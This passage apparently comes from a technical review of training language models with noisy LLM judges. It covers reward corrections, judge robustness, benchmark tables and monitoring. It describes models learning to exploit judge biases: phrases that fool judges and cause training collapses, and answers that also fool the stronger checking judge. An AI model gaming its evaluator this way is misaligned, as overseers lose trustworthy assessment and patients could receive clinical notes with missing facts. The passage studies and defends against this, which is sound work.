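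In that study, the reward made coverage and appropriateness diverge. A reward that adds points for each topic covered can encourage a model to write too much, the opposite of the omission example. How training changes a model depends on which faults the judge and the rubric penalise least.

Both studies rely on LLM judges to show that quality fell, and those judges are also biased. Neither study, nor any experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, measures how often the training judge misses a particular subtle error, such as a missing allergy or a strengthened diagnosis, and then tests whether training makes that error more common. The omission example is therefore a prediction that no study in this literature has tested directly. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that train a model, most use mathematical tasks, and 44 use a Qwen model.

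### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, the training program can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The backward correction solves the formula for expected reward to recover r:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

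Like the correction for totals, this one is right on average but magnifies random variation and requires good estimates of both rates. It also has no effect if applied before GRPO compares answers, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any added constant or scaling. Cai and colleagues therefore use it in place of the usual advantage.

The forward correction needs only b, the rate of wrong failures. It gives each passed answer a weight of b and each failed answer a weight of b − 1. Correct answers pass with probability 1 − b, so their average weight is

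(1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0

For flawed answers, the average weight is −(1 − a − b). On average, the correction leaves correct answers alone and makes flawed ones less likely.

In their main test, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker for mathematics, which rejects many correct answers because of their format. To estimate b, they had a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

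| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

*Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.*

The correction improved on the rule-based checker's results by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using an LLM judge as the only source of reward did worse than the rules for all four models and left Llama below its starting point. Letting the small model overturn rejections directly also did worse than the rules alone for three of the four. The small model's verdicts were more useful for estimating an error rate than as individual rewards.

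Gains were larger with artificial errors. In one test, the checker wrongly failed 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, which breaks the assumption of constant error rates. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with one correction and 31.9% with the other. Egashira and colleagues are more skeptical of this approach, which they describe as effectively a change in the learning rate.

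Neither correction would solve the omission problem, because each applies the same rescaling to every note. The invented judge fails 10% of correct notes, so b is 0.10. Under the forward correction, the average weight is 0 for a correct note, −0.02 for one with an omission and −0.40 for one with a false statement. The model that always omits the fact therefore still scores higher, averaging −0.02, than the model that gets it wrong in one note in ten, which averages −0.04. Correcting omissions separately would require knowing which notes have them, and the judge fails to detect those notes.

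Gupta and Joshi point out that neither correction has been tested in cases where a model can learn to make the judge pass wrong answers. When the errors in the answer key came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

### Better judges and outside checks

Another remedy is to train the judge to ignore irrelevant features. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish a judge's errors, which come from limited knowledge or reasoning, from biases toward features such as length or a confident tone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse answer contained a subtle mistake and often had one of these features. Adding such a feature overturned 26.9% of the judge's correct verdicts before training and 10.8% afterward.

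But the judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.1%, so it became harder to distract without becoming much better at finding errors. Its accuracy was higher, at 77.4%, on pairs with the features added. In most of the tests, the feature favoured the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to treat the feature as a sign of a worse answer. A model trained with this judge could then learn to avoid citations or confident wording even where they are appropriate.

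Li and colleagues trained their judge on the phrases that had fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that this method prevented all eight collapses caused by wrong passes in their experiments, but a new search found phrases that still fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. It depends on developers finding the exploits before the model being trained does.

Occasional access to a perfect checker helps more generally. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, models that would otherwise have plateaued improved later instead. Preventing a collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. A free program can serve as the perfect checker for arithmetic, but at the same scale clinicians would have to read 12,800 notes to check every tenth step and 64,000 to check every second one.

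Developers can also check during training whether the model is exploiting its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. Constant generosity in either judge doesn't affect this test, because it doesn't change how fast that judge's scores rise.

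The test assumes the stronger judge doesn't have the same weakness. If both judges overlook omissions, the gap between them will stay the same while the notes lose facts. Gupta and Joshi describe a related failure in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. For clinical notes, the second check would therefore need to come from a method known to find omissions, or from a clinician with the transcript.
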